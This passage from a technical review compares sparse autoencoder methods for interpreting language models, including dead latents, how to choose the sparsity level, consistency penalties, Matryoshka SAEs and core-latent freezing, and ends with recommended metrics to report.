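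Nesting seems to cause very few additional dead latents in SAEs trained on a language model at a higher L0. *C²R* reports that 0.10% of latents were dead in Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.06% in BatchTopK SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues do not report the share of dead latents, so it is unclear whether their SAEs at an L0 of 20 or 40 had the same problem as those trained on artificial data.

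### JumpReLU's starting values

JumpReLU avoids direct competition between latents, but on *SynthSAEBench* the number of dead latents depended heavily on initialization. With an initial threshold of 0.1 and initial decoder directions of length 0.1, about 200 of the 4,096 latents were dead, and an SAE for GPT-2 small with the same settings had a similar number. Raising both values to 0.5 left far fewer dead latents on the synthetic data, and replacing the usual auxiliary loss with AuxK reduced the number further.

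The researchers don't know why the starting values matter so much. They used Anthropic's recipe without its starting biases, because those biases target a firing rate of 10,000/m, where m is the number of latents, and this would be above 1 with only 4,096 latents. The missing biases could contribute to the sensitivity, and training wider SAEs with and without them would test this.

### When the code is too sparse

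A low L0 can damage latents even when no feature is a child of another. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this on artificial data with perpendicular features. In the smallest experiment, each of five features was present in 40% of inputs, so an input contained two features on average. One feature tended to occur with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE started at the correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first.

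This mixing can lower the squared error. Suppose 30% of French texts mention Paris, and the SAE is too sparse to activate a separate Paris latent. The error on French texts is then lowest if the French latent adds 0.3 of the Paris direction every time it fires. This is the correct amount on average, though it is wrong for every individual text. If two features rarely occur together, minimizing squared error can also give one latent a negative component of the other feature. In the experiment with negative correlations, the four latents gained such components.

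Unlike absorption, this mixing doesn't require one feature to imply another, so it can affect far more latents. In a larger experiment with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were present on average, every latent mixed features at an L0 of 5. At an L0 of 18, some latents still mixed features, but many stayed correct.

The result also undermines comparisons based on reconstruction error. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true feature directions had 4.88. A researcher who plotted reconstruction against sparsity would therefore reject the correct SAE. When L0 is too low, a lower error isn't evidence of better latents, even though reconstruction error may be less noisy than other measures.

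The starting L0 matters too. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE learned the correct features. When they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong. This is another reason to increase sparsity gradually, besides protecting latents from early death.

### Choosing an L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a test that doesn't require labels:

1. Train SAEs at a range of L0 values, with all decoder directions at length 1.
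2. For each SAE, subtract the decoder bias c from a batch of b activation vectors and compute the dot product of each result with every decoder direction.
3. Sort all these projections from largest to smallest and take the one at position n × b.
4. Choose the L0 at which this value is lowest, or the point just before it rises sharply at low L0.

Most features are absent from any given input, so the input's projections onto most decoder directions should be close to zero. A latent that mixes many features will have larger projections, because one of those features is often present. For language models, the researchers recommend setting n to about half the number of latents. On the artificial data with 11 features per input, both the value and the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions were lowest at an L0 of 11.

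For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the test indicated an L0 of 200 to 250. Across over 100 tasks, detecting labelled concepts from a few latents worked best at about the same L0. Results for another layer of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3.2-1B indicated an L0 of about 200. Most public SAEs on the website Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

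That conclusion extends results from three layers of two small models to many others. The test is also less clear on language models than on artificial data. At one layer, the value barely changed over a wide range of L0, and for JumpReLU SAEs it had a clear minimum only with a suitable n. A single best L0 may not exist. Based on the projections, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed to mix more features.

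In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) repeatedly retrained SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and checked which important latents were selected again. Many were at k = 160 and k = 320, but few were at k between 20 and 80. This fits the recommended L0 of around 200, although the SAEs were of a different kind.

In the first-letter tests by Chanin and colleagues, however, the best L0 was only 25 to 100, depending on the layer. Those tests relied on the main latents for each letter, while the broader tests used up to 16 latents per concept. On *SynthSAEBench*, latents detected more occurrences of their features at a higher L0 but also produced more false positives. The best L0 can therefore depend on whether missed occurrences or false positives matter more.

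The number of features present isn't always the right target for L0 either. *SynthSAEBench* found that an L0 of 25 works well for most of its SAEs, even though its data has about 34 features per input. The data has four times as many features as the SAEs have latents, so an SAE can't represent every feature that is present.

### Penalising similar latents

*C²R* reduces absorption by adding a penalty to an existing SAE. Applying this consistency penalty equally to all latents would push unrelated features together, so the full version compares each latent i only with the latent j whose decoder direction is most similar, and averages the following over all latents:

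q² (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

Here q is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, with negative values set to zero, and ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over the batch.

With the factor q², the correct two-feature SAE has a penalty of zero because its decoder directions are perpendicular. The absorbed SAE has a penalty of 0.38, using averages over inputs instead of sums. The factor therefore also pushes similar decoder directions apart.

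OrtSAE, an earlier method, uses only this second kind of pressure. These are results for Gemma-2-2B at layer 12, with absorption measured at k = 100 and averaged over five training runs:

| SAE | Absorption | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 0.06% |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 4.61% |
| BatchTopK with the consistency penalty | 6.6% | 0.90% |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 0.10% |

The consistency penalty and OrtSAE's penalty both reduced absorption but left more latents dead than BatchTopK did. Out of 65,536 latents, about 40 were dead with BatchTopK, 590 with the consistency penalty and 3,000 with OrtSAE. The consistency penalty may leave fewer latents dead than OrtSAE because it is weaker for latents with small activations.

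OrtSAE and the consistency penalty have overlapping 95% confidence intervals for absorption, so most of the penalty's benefit could come from pushing decoder directions apart rather than from consistency across inputs. The penalty may also have little direct effect on absorbing latents that overlap only slightly with the main latent. For example, if the latent for "short" were only as similar to the main S latent as it is to the S probe (0.12), its weight q² would be 0.014.

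*C²R* presents its consistency penalty as the best of the methods that preserve reconstruction, a group from which it excludes Matryoshka SAEs. But Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.960 on how well the reconstruction preserves the language model's output, compared with 0.963 for the consistency penalty. If that difference is acceptable, Matryoshka SAEs offer the lowest absorption and add almost no dead latents.

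The paper doesn't measure shrinkage, although its penalty could cause some. Suppose a latent fires alone with a decoder direction of length 1, and the penalty has an effective weight of κ. If X is the square root of the feature's average squared strength over all inputs, the best activation is:

a = x (1 − κ/(2X))

Every activation of the latent shrinks by the same percentage, and rare features lose more because their X is smaller. At κ = 0.05, the parent feature would lose 5% and the child feature 11%. The actual effect may be much smaller, since κ is close to zero for latents without a similar neighbour. Computing ρ, the relative reconstruction bias, before and after adding the penalty would be a first check.

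### Freezing a core of latents

Martin-Linares and Ling start from Matryoshka SAEs and try to keep the most useful latents across training runs. Each cycle works as follows:

1. Train a Matryoshka SAE.
2. Score each latent in the smallest reconstruction by its activation times the effect that a small change along its decoder direction would have on the language model's prediction loss.
3. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score.
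4. Copy their encoder directions into a new SAE, freeze them, and reset everything else.

After seven cycles at k = 320, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two. The researchers trained new SAEs around these latents at several values of L0. Their plots show lower absorption in the new SAEs than in ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, but automatic explanations of the latents became much less accurate at the lowest L0 values.

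Freezing the encoder directions could help because it stops a parent latent from learning a negative component along its child's direction. In the main version, core latents also don't compete for the k active slots, so stronger latents can't displace them. This makes the SAE less sparse than its nominal k, and a higher L0 often lowers absorption by itself. In a second version, core latents did compete and the trends were similar, so the extra activity probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

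The method can also produce nearly silent latents. When the researchers used a core of random encoder directions, the core's average activity fell towards zero during training because the frozen latents couldn't turn towards useful directions. At k = 640, the reconstruction failed altogether after the first cycle. The paper doesn't report the share of dead latents or a measure of shrinkage, so the method's effect on either is unknown.

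### What to report together

None of these three absorption remedies comes with a published measurement of shrinkage, and only *C²R* gives the share of dead latents. A practitioner who changes the sparsity rule or adds a penalty should report at least the following for the old and new SAE:

- the measured L0, including any latents exempt from the limit, and the explained variance
- the share of latents that never fire, the number of tokens tested, and how many latents fire only very rarely
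- the relative reconstruction bias ρ
- full and partial absorption separately, with the recall and precision of the main latents

All of these should come from the same trained SAEs, at several values of L0 and from several random starts. Otherwise, a paper could take its absorption rate from an SAE with a high L0 and its evidence of sparsity from a different SAE. The L0 values should include low ones, because the extra dead latents in Matryoshka SAEs appeared at an L0 of 15 and could easily be missed at 100.
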